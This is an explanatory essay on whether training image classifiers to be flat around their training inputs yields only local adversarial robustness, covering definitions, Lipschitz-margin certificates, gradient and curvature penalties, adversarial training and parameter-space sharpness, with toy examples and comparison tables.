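# Does flattening a classifier in some regions of input space give only local robustness?

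## What "flat", "local" and "global" mean

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "ship" or "deer", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Neural networks learn to do this from labelled examples, and a well-trained network makes few mistakes on new inputs of the same kind. But someone can usually fool it by altering an input slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) traces the problem back to spam filtering, where the spammer edits a message until the filter lets it through.

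Some defences flatten a classifier by training it so that its output barely changes around chosen inputs, usually the training examples, in the hope that small alterations to them will do no harm. A common objection is that this gives only "local" robustness. Whether the objection is true, and whether it matters, depends a good deal on definitions, because researchers use each of "flat", "local" and "global" in several senses.

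### Scores, margins and attacks

An input x is a list of numbers. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. The network computes a number for each class from x, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision function is the map from inputs to scores. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores.

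Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to reduce the loss. The loss is large when the network favours the wrong class and close to zero when it strongly favours the right one. The usual loss is cross-entropy. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the true class's score minus the other's, so reducing the loss increases m.

The input gradient gives the rate at which a score (or the loss) changes as each number in the input changes by itself. With a single input number, it is the slope. A norm measures the size of a change to the whole input, and different norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a largest single change of 0.1, a Euclidean length of 2.8, and a sum of changes of 78.4. A radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is stated. Below, ε is the perturbation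 radius, the largest change considered in a stated norm.

An adversarial example is an input within that radius of the original that the network assigns to a different class. Attackers who know the network usually find such inputs by following the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input number up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the input back whenever a step takes it outside the radius. In *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network that classified 99.30% of clean MNIST digits correctly. When they allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, its accuracy fell to 33.69% under FGSM and to 2.04% under forty steps of PGD.

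Both attacks need a usable gradient. Where the gradient is tiny or misleading, they can fail even though adversarial examples are nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it is one reason to use the word "flat" carefully.

### What stays still, and what moves

A claim of flatness leaves two things open: which quantity barely changes, and what one varies to find out.

"Flat" can describe a classifier's scores or its loss, and the loss can be flat where the scores are steep. Suppose a two-class network has a score gap of 20x, so that it picks the positive class for every x above 0, and suppose the true class at x = 1 is positive. The score gap there rises by 20 for every unit of x, but the cross-entropy loss is only about two billionths, and its slope is about 0.00000004 in size. A flat loss may therefore only mean that the network is confident. With two classes, flat scores do imply a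 flat loss, because the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the true class's score minus the other's, and this never changes faster than m.

As for what varies, the default sense of "flat" is flatness in input space: hold the network fixed and alter the input. Xu and colleagues measure it for the loss, as the largest gradient norm anywhere within ε of the input, and they prove the bound one would hope for: inside that radius the loss rises by at most ε times this largest norm. (They actually label this largest norm "local flatness", so a high value means the surface is not flat.)

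Flatness in parameter space means that the loss changes little when the weights move and the input stays fixed. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) study how much the robust loss, which is the loss on adversarial examples, changes when they perturb the weights. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) use relative sharpness, written κ, which is the squared norm of the last layer's weights times the trace of the Hessian of the loss in those weights. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, and its trace adds up the curvature along each weight, so a small κ means the loss is flat. They derive an exact formula for κ under cross-entropy loss. One of its factors shrinks towards zero as the network's predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so confidence flattens the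 loss in parameter space as well as in input space.

Parameter space and input space are connected. In a linear model the score is weights times input, so changing the weights can reproduce the effect of a small change to the input. Walter and colleagues start from this observation but add that it oversimplifies nonlinear networks. The score can be much more sensitive to the input than to the weights, even in a model with one input x and one weight a. In this example the score is tanh(ax), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0, and the sign of the score decides the class. At x = 0.1 and a = 5, the score changes at a rate of about 0.08 as the weight moves and about 3.9 as the input moves. The ratio between the two rates is a/x, which is 50 here. So when Walter and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "flatness implies local but not global adversarial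 robustness", they mean flatness in parameter space, and the conclusion does not transfer as it stands to a network flattened in input space.

### The margin divided by the slope

A classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if it assigns every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε the same class as x. This definition depends only on the assigned classes, not on scores or losses, and it doesn't require the class to be correct. Robustness at a given radius either holds or doesn't, while flatness comes in degrees, so we need a way to relate the two.

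The Lipschitz constant links flatness to robustness. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over some region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard result that, for a differentiable function on a convex region such as a ball, this constant equals the largest gradient norm in the region. Which gradient norm to use depends on how input changes are measured. If they are measured by the largest change to any pixel, the gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

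Now suppose the network puts x in class c. For any input x′, let m(x′) be the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes. Class c wins for as long as m(x′) is positive, and m(x) is the margin at the starting point. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of m over the ball of radius R around x. Then for every x′ in the ball

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L‖x′ − x‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖x′ − x‖ is below m(x)/L. Since the inequality holds only inside the ball, R caps the result, and the class cannot change for any alteration smaller than

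min(R, m(x)/L).

Hein and Andriushchenko proved this guarantee in 2017, with a separate slope for each rival class and with R chosen to give the best result. A bigger ball raises the cap, but L can only stay the same or grow, because the ball may include points where the margin changes faster. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave a shorter proof in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It can be pictured as two lines through the margin at x, with slopes +L and −L. The graph of m has to stay inside the double cone they form, so the class cannot change before the lower line reaches zero. Weng and colleagues also extended the result to networks with ReLU units, whose output has kinks where no ordinary gradient exists.

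A small slope guarantees robustness only if the margin is large enough relative to it. Dividing every score in a network by ten makes all the slopes ten times smaller, but it does the same to the margins, so no input becomes any safer. The guarantee also depends on L, which bounds the slope throughout the ball. It doesn't use the slope at x itself, although that slope is the easiest to compute and the one a flattening method can reduce most directly.

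### A worked example

The toy classifier with score tanh(ax) shows what goes wrong when one uses the slope at the centre instead. It has two training inputs, one at −1 in the negative class and one at +1 in the positive class. The score is the gap between the positive and the negative class, so its absolute value is the margin. The two cases to compare are a = 1 and a = 5.

| | a = 1 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
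| Score at the training input x = 1 | 0.76 | 0.9999 |
| Slope at that input | 0.42 | 0.0009 |
| Steepest slope anywhere (at x = 0) | 1 | 5 |
| Score divided by slope at the input | 1.8 | about 1,100 |
| Certified distance, slope bounded over the best ball | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Certified distance, steepest slope anywhere | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| True distance to a change of class | 1 | 1 |

Raising a makes the classifier more than 450 times flatter at its training inputs but doesn't change how it classifies any input. The score is positive exactly when x is positive, whatever the value of a, so the boundary stays at 0 and the training inputs stay at distance 1 from it. Estimating the safe distance by dividing the score by the slope at the training input gives about 1,100 instead of 1. Even at a = 1, this shortcut gives 1.8, which is too large.

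Flattening the score near the ends makes it steeper in the middle, because it still has to climb from nearly −1 to nearly +1 between inputs −1 and +1. A bound over the ball reflects this, and both certified distances in the table fall as a increases. These distances are below the true distance in every case, so they never overstate robustness.

The two certificates bound the slope over regions of different sizes, and the gap between them widens as a grows. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that this should be expected in general, because an ideal robust classifier is roughly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and a slope bound over all inputs reflects only the transitions. In their experiments, the local slope bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

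A third input, at 0.1, belongs to the positive class. For both values of a, the classifier labels it correctly but a move of 0.1 takes it to the boundary, so flattening the classifier at ±1, by any amount, doesn't make it more robust at this input.

The toy model cannot show whether flattening moves the boundary, because its only weight has no effect on the boundary's position. A real network has millions of weights, and a penalty on slopes near the training data may well push boundaries away from that data. The toy model does show that a small slope at an input does not determine the input's distance to the boundary, which can be anything.

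Checking the slope at many random points in the ball, not just at the centre, doesn't reliably fix the shortcut, because the samples can miss the steep parts. CLEVER, a score proposed by Weng and colleagues, samples gradients at random points around the input and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the largest. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and built a counterexample that rounds each input number to one of 255 levels per unit before it enters the network. The network behaves almost as before and is just as easy to fool, but its output is now a staircase, so the slope at a random point is almost always zero. Replacing the jumps with narrow enough ramps keeps the function Lipschitz, and random samples are still unlikely to land on the steep parts. The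 toy behaves similarly when a is very large. At a = 500, only about 4 in 1,000 random points within distance 1 of the training input have a slope above 1.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply from the CLEVER side, points out that the method uses the class scores before they are squashed into probabilities, so saturation at the output cannot hide the slope. It adds that if many random samples are taken, some will probably fall outside a small masked region. Both points are fair, but neither covers the toy, where the squashing is part of the score. The sampling argument also shows only what is probable, whereas min(R, m(x)/L) is a guaranteed bound.

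### From one input to all of them

Local robustness concerns a single input. There are several ways to extend it beyond one input, and most of them have been called "global" at some point.

The smallest extension of local robustness is to a finite dataset. Walter and colleagues call a classifier robust over a dataset if it is locally robust at every input in it, all with the same radius. The input closest to the decision boundary therefore limits the radius. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) fit a linear classifier that takes a single number to five training inputs, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. It classifies all five correctly, with its boundary at about 0.6946. The input 0.4 is almost 0.3 from the boundary, but 0.7 is only about 0.0054 away, so the classifier is robust over the dataset only up to a radius of about 0.0054.

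A dataset normally represents a distribution from which future inputs will also be drawn. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, define a classifier's "astuteness" at radius ε as the probability that an input drawn from the distribution keeps its correct class throughout the ball of radius ε around it. In practice, researchers estimate this with robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under a stated attack. This estimate may be too high, because an attack can miss inputs that would change the class. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs proven to keep their correct class throughout the ball, may be too low. All of these figures depend on the distribution as well as the classifier. If the toy's inputs are only ever −1 and +1, its astuteness is 100% at any radius below 1. If they are spread evenly between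 −1 and +1, its astuteness is 1 − ε, or 90% at a radius of 0.1. The value of a again makes no difference.

Strict global robustness applies to all inputs, regardless of the data distribution, and requires that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that on real-valued inputs, only a classifier that gives every input the same class can satisfy it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) avoids this problem by letting the classifier refuse to answer, with refusal built into the network as an extra class. It calls a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, the classifier either gives both the same class or refuses at least one. In the toy example at ε = 0.2, refusing every input from −0.1 to 0.1 is enough. The classifier then still answers on the training inputs but refuses the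 input at 0.1. Refusing every input would also meet the definition, so claims of global robustness in this sense should be reported with accuracy.

Another definition, common among people who formally verify networks, doesn't refer to classes. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that a chosen output differ by no more than δ for any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a stated box. (In the Walter paper, δ is the radius and ε is the tolerated rise in loss.) This definition suits controllers. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar road conditions should produce similar commands. It suits classifiers less well because, as Izza and Marques-Silva note, two outputs can be very close and still fall on different sides of a boundary. It does reflect what flattening does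 to the toy between its training inputs. At ε = 0.1, the smallest δ that works is 0.10 when a = 1 and 0.49 when a = 5, so the version that is flatter at its training inputs is about five times worse by this measure.

"Local" and "global" also describe Lipschitz constants, where they don't indicate the kind of robustness. A global constant bounds the slope over all inputs, but one can use it to certify a single input, as with the figure of 0.20 in the table. Leino and colleagues' network uses global constants to check whether each prediction is locally robust.

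### Two meanings of "only local"

Someone who says that flattening gives only local robustness may mean that the protection reaches only a short distance from a given input, or that it holds at only some inputs. These two problems have different remedies.

In the Walter paper, "local" and "global" mostly concern distance from an input. Flatness guarantees robustness around the points where it is measured, but what happens farther away is an open question. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) uses the same words to distinguish between sets of inputs. Its "global flatness" is the steepest slope of the loss within a small fixed radius of an input, averaged over the data distribution, and the paper contrasts this with flatness on the training data. The "global" measure extends no farther from each input than the "local" one.

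In the toy example, protecting the training inputs out to a large distance does not protect every input. The training inputs, at ±1, are safe out to a distance of 1, the most possible with two classes and a boundary halfway between them. At a radius of 0.5, the protection holds at ±1 but fails at every input between −0.5 and 0.5. At a radius of 0.01, almost every input is protected, but the radius is too small to be of much use.

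On real data, people check far fewer inputs than exist. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that designers want to know whether a network is robust in the ball around every input. Verifying this is infeasible for networks of useful size, so designers verify the balls around a test set and treat the result as an estimate. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that this estimate guarantees nothing about unchecked balls, though it helps in comparing networks. They also found that the closest two MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in their most different pixel, and that most images are considerably further from their nearest neighbour. At a radius of 0.1, which Yang and colleagues list as typical for MNIST, no two of the verified balls touch.

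## How training makes a classifier flat around chosen inputs

A training procedure can directly lower a classifier's sensitivity only at the points where it takes measurements. Every method below starts from the training examples. Some measure only there, while others also test points within a set distance of them. Depending on the method, they measure the slope of the loss, the slopes of the scores, curvature, or the loss at the worst nearby point they can find.

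Most of the methods add a sensitivity penalty. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at training input x with its correct label. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓ(x) over the training set, and penalised training minimises the average of

ℓ(x) + λ · penalty(x),

where the number λ sets the weight of flatness against fitting the labels. If λ is too large, the cheapest solution is to give every input nearly the same scores, which is perfectly flat and no better than guessing.

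### The slope at the training example

The oldest penalty is the squared length of the input gradient, ‖∇ℓ(x)‖². Drucker and LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s as "double backpropagation", to help networks do better on new data. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's derivatives, works backwards from the loss. The first backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The second differentiates its squared length with respect to the weights, so that training can adjust them to shrink the gradient.

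Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used this as a defence, with cross-entropy as the loss. They trained small networks on MNIST and two similar datasets and attacked them with FGSM. The penalised networks stayed accurate on adversarial examples made for other networks, and at large radii they were generally more accurate than networks trained on FGSM examples. They looked vulnerable when the attack used their own gradients. One-step attacks like FGSM were a common test in 2017, but they are too weak to establish robustness.

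The Jacobian penalty acts on the network's outputs instead of the loss. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input number, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries. A confident network can have a flat loss even where its raw scores are steep. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the score gradients. The weight is the predicted probability minus one for the true class and the predicted probability for any other class, so all the weights approach zero as the network becomes certain of the right answer. Confidence alone can therefore make a penalty on the loss gradient small, but not a Jacobian penalty on the raw scores.

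It can still satisfy a Jacobian penalty on outputs that have passed through a squashing function. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2018), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, penalised the Jacobian of networks with such outputs and found that the activations gathered more densely in the saturated and linear parts of their range. The saturated parts are the flat ends of the S-curve, as in the toy classifier when a is large.

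### What a slope penalty leaves free

A Taylor expansion shows what all of these penalties miss. For a small change v to the input,

ℓ(x + v) = ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·v + ½ vᵀHv + higher-order terms,

where H is the Hessian of the loss, this time with respect to the input. Ordinary training lowers the first term. Over all changes of size at most ε, the second term is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ (in the gradient norm that matches the norm for v), and a slope penalty lowers that. The formula of the penalty contains nothing that restrains the curvature term or anything after it.

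Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, collect everything after the slope into one quantity, ω(ε). It is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its straight-line prediction, at any input and for any change of size up to ε. For their guarantee they use the negative of the margin as the loss. In terms of the margin m, a correctly classified input x is safe up to ε if

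(m(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇m(x)‖ ≥ ε.

Using the slope at the centre is valid here, unlike in the toy example, because ω(ε) accounts for the slope elsewhere. However, nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a network of realistic size. Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples, and they report that the resulting bound fails on some test images.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the leftover term matters. Suppose the loss has to rise by 0.5 before the class changes, and its slope at the training example is 0.1. If the loss is a straight line, the class changes at a distance of 5. If the second derivative is 1, it changes at 0.90, and if the second derivative is 100, at 0.099. If a penalty reduces the slope to zero, the last two distances become 1.0 and 0.1, so making the loss perfectly flat at the example barely increases them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via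 curvature regularization, and vice versa*, prove upper and lower bounds of this form for many dimensions, with the largest eigenvalue of H in place of the second derivative. The bounds assume that the quadratic approximation holds.

In the toy classifier, training can reduce the penalty through the leftover term alone. Once a exceeds about 0.8, the loss and the slope at the two training inputs both fall as a grows. Training with a slope penalty would therefore increase a without limit and never move the boundary. Rifai and colleagues describe the extreme case as a spike whose slope is zero at the tip and infinite right beside it. They expect that a network with enough capacity could come close to such a spike, though smooth activation functions rule out an actual one.

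### Measuring farther from the example

One way to restrain the leftover term is to measure the slope over a short step. Finlay and Oberman take a unit vector d along the gradient and replace the squared gradient length with

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)².

This avoids the second differentiation, which reduces the computation needed for training. The quotient also reflects some of the curvature between x and x + hd, but only some, because the step is tiny. They set h to 0.01. In the version meant for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, this changes each of the 3,072 numbers in an image from CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes) by about 0.0002, whereas an attack of radius 8/255 changes them by up to 0.03.

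Rifai and colleagues extend the flattening farther from each training example by evaluating the Jacobian penalty at a randomly shifted copy of it. On average, this equals the penalty at the example itself, plus a term proportional to the noise variance times the squared size of the outputs' Hessian, plus a remainder of uncertain sign. In their experiments, the penalty alone reduced the ordinary test error on MNIST from 1.82% to 1.31%, and the penalty with noise reduced it to 1.19%. They did not test the classifiers against adversarial attacks.

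Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, keep the Jacobian penalty and add a second one. They draw five random points at a fixed Euclidean distance from each training example and penalise the difference between the network's internal activations at the example and at those points. The Jacobian penalty is meant to push the decision boundary away from the example. The second penalty is meant to bring the loss gradient close to zero throughout the neighbourhood so that gradient-based attacks have no usable gradient to follow, which is close to deliberate gradient masking.

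CURE, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises curvature itself. They want to shrink every eigenvalue of H, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. Computing H outright would be far too expensive, so they compare two gradients a short distance apart:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h².

The finite step also helps detect bending in networks that use the popular ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The scores of such a network consist of linear pieces, so their exact second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Only a step long enough to cross from one piece to another can show the bending.

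Most random directions are of little use because only a few eigenvalues are large, so CURE uses directions chosen for their high curvature. *The Dark Side* (2022), which applies CURE to chip-design tasks such as finding lithography defects, describes the penalty as acting along the direction of gradient descent. The gradient is a sensible choice because it tends to align with the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after some training on adversarial examples, while for two random directions it would be about 0.02.

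Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search for the place where the straight-line prediction is worst. Their local linearity measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v·∇ℓ(x)|.

The linearity error γ(ε, x) resembles ω(ε), except that it is defined for a single input and counts errors in both directions. At any point x + v in the ball, the loss differs from ℓ(x) by at most |v·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). Training searches for the worst v with a few gradient steps, then penalises both the linearity error and the predicted change |v·∇ℓ(x)| there.

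Qin and colleagues find that penalizing the linearity error is often enough by itself, although adding the slope term helped, especially on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A linear function can be very steep in general, but penalizing the linearity error helps limit the slope here because cross-entropy can't go below zero. If the loss rises steeply in direction v and is nearly linear, it has to fall about as steeply in direction −v, and it would soon become negative. This gives v·∇ℓ(x) ≤ ℓ(x) + γ(ε, x), so the slope must be small when the loss and the linearity error are both small.

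Local flatness regularisation, from Xu and colleagues, alternates between two steps during training. With the weights fixed, an attack-style search looks for the point x′ within ε of x where the gradient norm is largest. Then, with x′ fixed, training updates the weights to reduce ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x′)‖. When ε = 0, x′ = x and the method becomes the ordinary gradient penalty.

Xu and colleagues disagree with Qin and colleagues, arguing that flatness matters and linearity is unnecessary. They point to plots in which their robust network's loss surface is flat but not linear. However, a flat enough surface is also nearly linear by Qin's measure, γ(ε, x), which narrows the disagreement. If the gradient norm never exceeds G inside the ball, the loss and its straight-line prediction each change by at most εG, so γ(ε, x) is at most 2εG. Both methods also have a more practical limitation, because the bounds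 need the true maximum over the ball, while training reduces only the largest value the search found.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training contains no measure of slope or curvature. It minimises the average of

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + v).

In adversarial training, PGD searches for the change v to each example x that raises the loss most, and training then updates the weights to reduce the loss at x + v. Since the loss can't be negative, pushing its maximum over the ball towards zero keeps the loss within a narrow range everywhere in the ball. This flattens the values of the loss first, and the loss could still have steep ripples within that range.

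For very small radii the method does reduce to a slope penalty. The first-order Taylor expansion puts the worst change at ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖, so, as Xu and colleagues show, training on FGSM examples amounts to minimising ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ up to terms of order ε². Finlay and Oberman derive a link at larger radii by relaxing the problem. They let the attacker make changes of any size but charge a cost of ‖v‖²/(2s), where s is a positive number. The average of the attacker's best result is then at most the average of

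ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖², with λ = s/(1 − sC),

where C is the largest curvature of the loss at any input. The bound requires s to be below 1/C. On a strongly curved loss surface, the slope penalty therefore stands in only for an attacker who has to pay a great deal for every move.

Measurements confirm that adversarial training lowers curvature as well as the loss, provided that the inner search is good enough. Qin and colleagues tracked γ(8/255, x) on CIFAR-10 during training and found that it was on the order of 10 when training used one or two steps of PGD, but on the order of 0.1 with four or more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a trained CIFAR-10 network and continued its training for a few rounds on adversarial examples, after which the large eigenvalues of H shrank sharply. At radius 4/255, the network's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under twenty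 steps of PGD. Where the loss is nearly linear, one step in the gradient direction raises it almost as much as twenty steps can, so FGSM is almost as effective as PGD.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each step of the inner search needs another pass through the network. Much of the interest in penalties comes from the hope of getting the same result with less of it.

### How much robustness the penalties buy

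Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, went back to the simplest penalty, the gradient at the unaltered training image. They minimised

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixels. Their main network was a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built on the transformer architecture, which they trained on ImageNet. They tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed battery of attacks that includes one using no gradients at all.

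The table lists this result with earlier ones. Each row compares a penalty with adversarial training, both measured by the same researchers. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The first percentage is robust accuracy, and the one in brackets is accuracy on unaltered images. Networks and attacks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Work | Data, radius | Attack | Penalty | Adversarial training |
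|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, curvature | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 41.4% (83.1%) | 45.8% (87.3%) |
| Finlay and Oberman, slope | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best of four attacks | 41.3% (91.0%) | 54.0% (83.7%) |
| Qin and colleagues, linearity | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD-type, aimed at every wrong class | 52.8% (86.3%) | 49.8% (85.3%) |
| Xu and colleagues, steepest point | MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps | 96.8% (99.5%) | 95.4% (99.5%) |
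| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, slope | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 39.6% (77.7%) | 42.1% (69.8%) |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, slope | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 51.6% (77.8%) | 56.1% (77.2%) |

The two penalties that search the whole ball do better than adversarial training, and the others do worse. We would expect this from the Taylor expansion, but the evidence that the first two do better is thin. Xu and colleagues tested only on MNIST, and the three-point lead in Qin's row is over Qin and colleagues' own implementation of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues also reported 47% on ImageNet at 4/255, a record in 2019, and their method trained five times faster than adversarial training. By 2024 adversarial training had reached 59.6% at the same radius with a larger Swin Transformer, according to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

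Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about 5%, but in their results a network adversarially trained at 8/255 beats their penalised network by almost 13 points at that radius. At 2/255, their penalised network reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for a network adversarially trained at that radius. Their ImageNet network kept the right label among its top five guesses for 47% of images at 2/255 and only 4% at 8/255.

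On the Swin Transformer, the gap between the penalised network and its competitor also widens with the radius, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. It grows faster than the radius, as expected if a term of order ε² causes it. The competitor was trained at 4/255, so one trained for the smaller radii might have done better there. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap kept growing at larger radii but stayed below 10 points. The penalised network needed about 63% of the competitor's training time.

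Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the same penalty's much worse earlier results mainly to the activation function. They trained copies of a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, that differed only in their activations. With ReLU, the penalty produced 6.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and ordinary accuracy fell to 16.9%. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, robust accuracy was 30.0% and ordinary accuracy was 60.3%. The same switch raised robust accuracy under adversarial training only from 31.6% to 32.6%. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at each kink, so following the derivative of the penalty need not reduce the penalty. The optimiser also mattered, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training and can make a less adaptive method collapse.

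In the Swin Transformer, which is a smooth architecture, the slope penalty also reduced curvature at the images themselves, even though its formula has no curvature term. The average size of the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian was about a million in the ordinary model, 0.79 with the slope penalty, and 0.75 with adversarial training. So curvature need not grow when the penalty leaves it unconstrained.

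Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss surfaces of the two networks while moving from clean images towards adversarial ones. Both networks started with similar gradient norms and became steeper, but the penalised network steepened faster, and its curvature rose sharply just outside the starting point. The researchers suggest that it may have overfitted to the clean images, so that measurements taken there make it look as good as the adversarially trained network. Even so, its protection extends beyond an infinitesimal neighbourhood. It classified half of the test images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, although the penalty had been applied only to clean images.

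### The slopes of the other classes

The gradient penalty has another gap, unrelated to distance. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) consider a penalty on the gradient of the labelled class's score. They interpret each class score as the logarithm of a joint density over inputs and labels, up to a constant. Under that interpretation, the penalty smooths the density only for the labelled class, so the network can still use unreliable features that affect the scores of other classes.

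The same point follows from the margin, without using densities, because the margin can shrink when the correct class's score falls or when a rival's score rises. Suppose the correct class, A, has a score of 5 and a slope of 0 at some training input, while class B has a score of 0 and a slope of 50. If both slopes stay the same, a move of just over 0.1 changes the predicted class. A penalty on the slope of A's score is zero here. A penalty on the cross-entropy gradient includes B's slope, but multiplies it by B's predicted probability of 0.0067, which reduces it to about 0.33. A Jacobian penalty on the scores includes the full slope of 50.

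As a remedy, Yang and Akhtar's team propose penalising the gradient of log Σ exp(score), where the sum runs over all classes. This gradient is the average of the score gradients, weighted by predicted probability. In the example it is also about 0.33, so for a confident network the remedy has much the same blind spot as the cross-entropy penalty.

Their experiments still favour it. They used BlockMNIST, in which each digit has a meaningless block above or below it, and measured how much the block contributed to the network's output. The score was 3.66 for an ordinary network, 3.46 with the gradient penalty, 2.31 with PGD adversarial training and 2.26 with their own penalty. Yet under a PGD attack that limited the largest change to any pixel, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 0% to 21.1%, and their own penalty raised it to 29.4%. So a network can become much harder to attack near its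 training images while still relying on a block that carries no information about the digit.

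## The view that protection ends with the flat region

The penalised Swin Transformer fell further behind adversarial training as the attacker was allowed to make larger changes to the input. One explanation is that flattening protects an input only as far as the flat region around it extends. Walter and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in a paper on flatness presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They measure flatness in parameter space, and by "only local" they mean close to the input where flatness was measured.

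Walter and colleagues were responding to a more hopeful idea, that training which settles on flat minima (weights that can shift a little without raising the loss) also produces robust networks. Stutz and colleagues had found evidence for this in a correlation of 0.85, across many adversarially trained networks, between robustness and flatness of the robust loss in parameter space. But smooth activation functions such as GELU seemed to make networks flatter without clearly making them more robust. A correlation across networks also doesn't show how far from an input the protection reaches, so Walter and colleagues set out to derive a formula that includes distance.

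### The three factors of relative sharpness

Their derivation splits the network into a feature extractor φ and a last layer. The feature extractor turns the input x into a list of numbers called features, φ(x). The last layer multiplies these by a table of weights w, with one row per class, to produce the scores wφ(x). The softmax function then turns the scores into predicted probabilities ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on, which add up to 1.

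For a single input and cross-entropy loss, Walter and colleagues show that relative sharpness (‖w‖² times the trace of the loss Hessian in w) comes to

κ = ‖w‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖².

The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights of class j is (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)φ(x), where yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again removes yⱼ, because it is a constant, and leaves ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) times a squared feature on each diagonal entry of the Hessian. Adding up the diagonal gives the formula for κ. It doesn't contain the true label, so κ is the same whether the network is right or wrong.

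The middle factor depends only on the network's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both classes have probability 0.5, 0.18 when one class has probability 0.9, and 0.02 when one has probability 0.99. If ‖w‖² is 16 and the features have norm 1, κ falls from 8 to 2.9 to 0.32.

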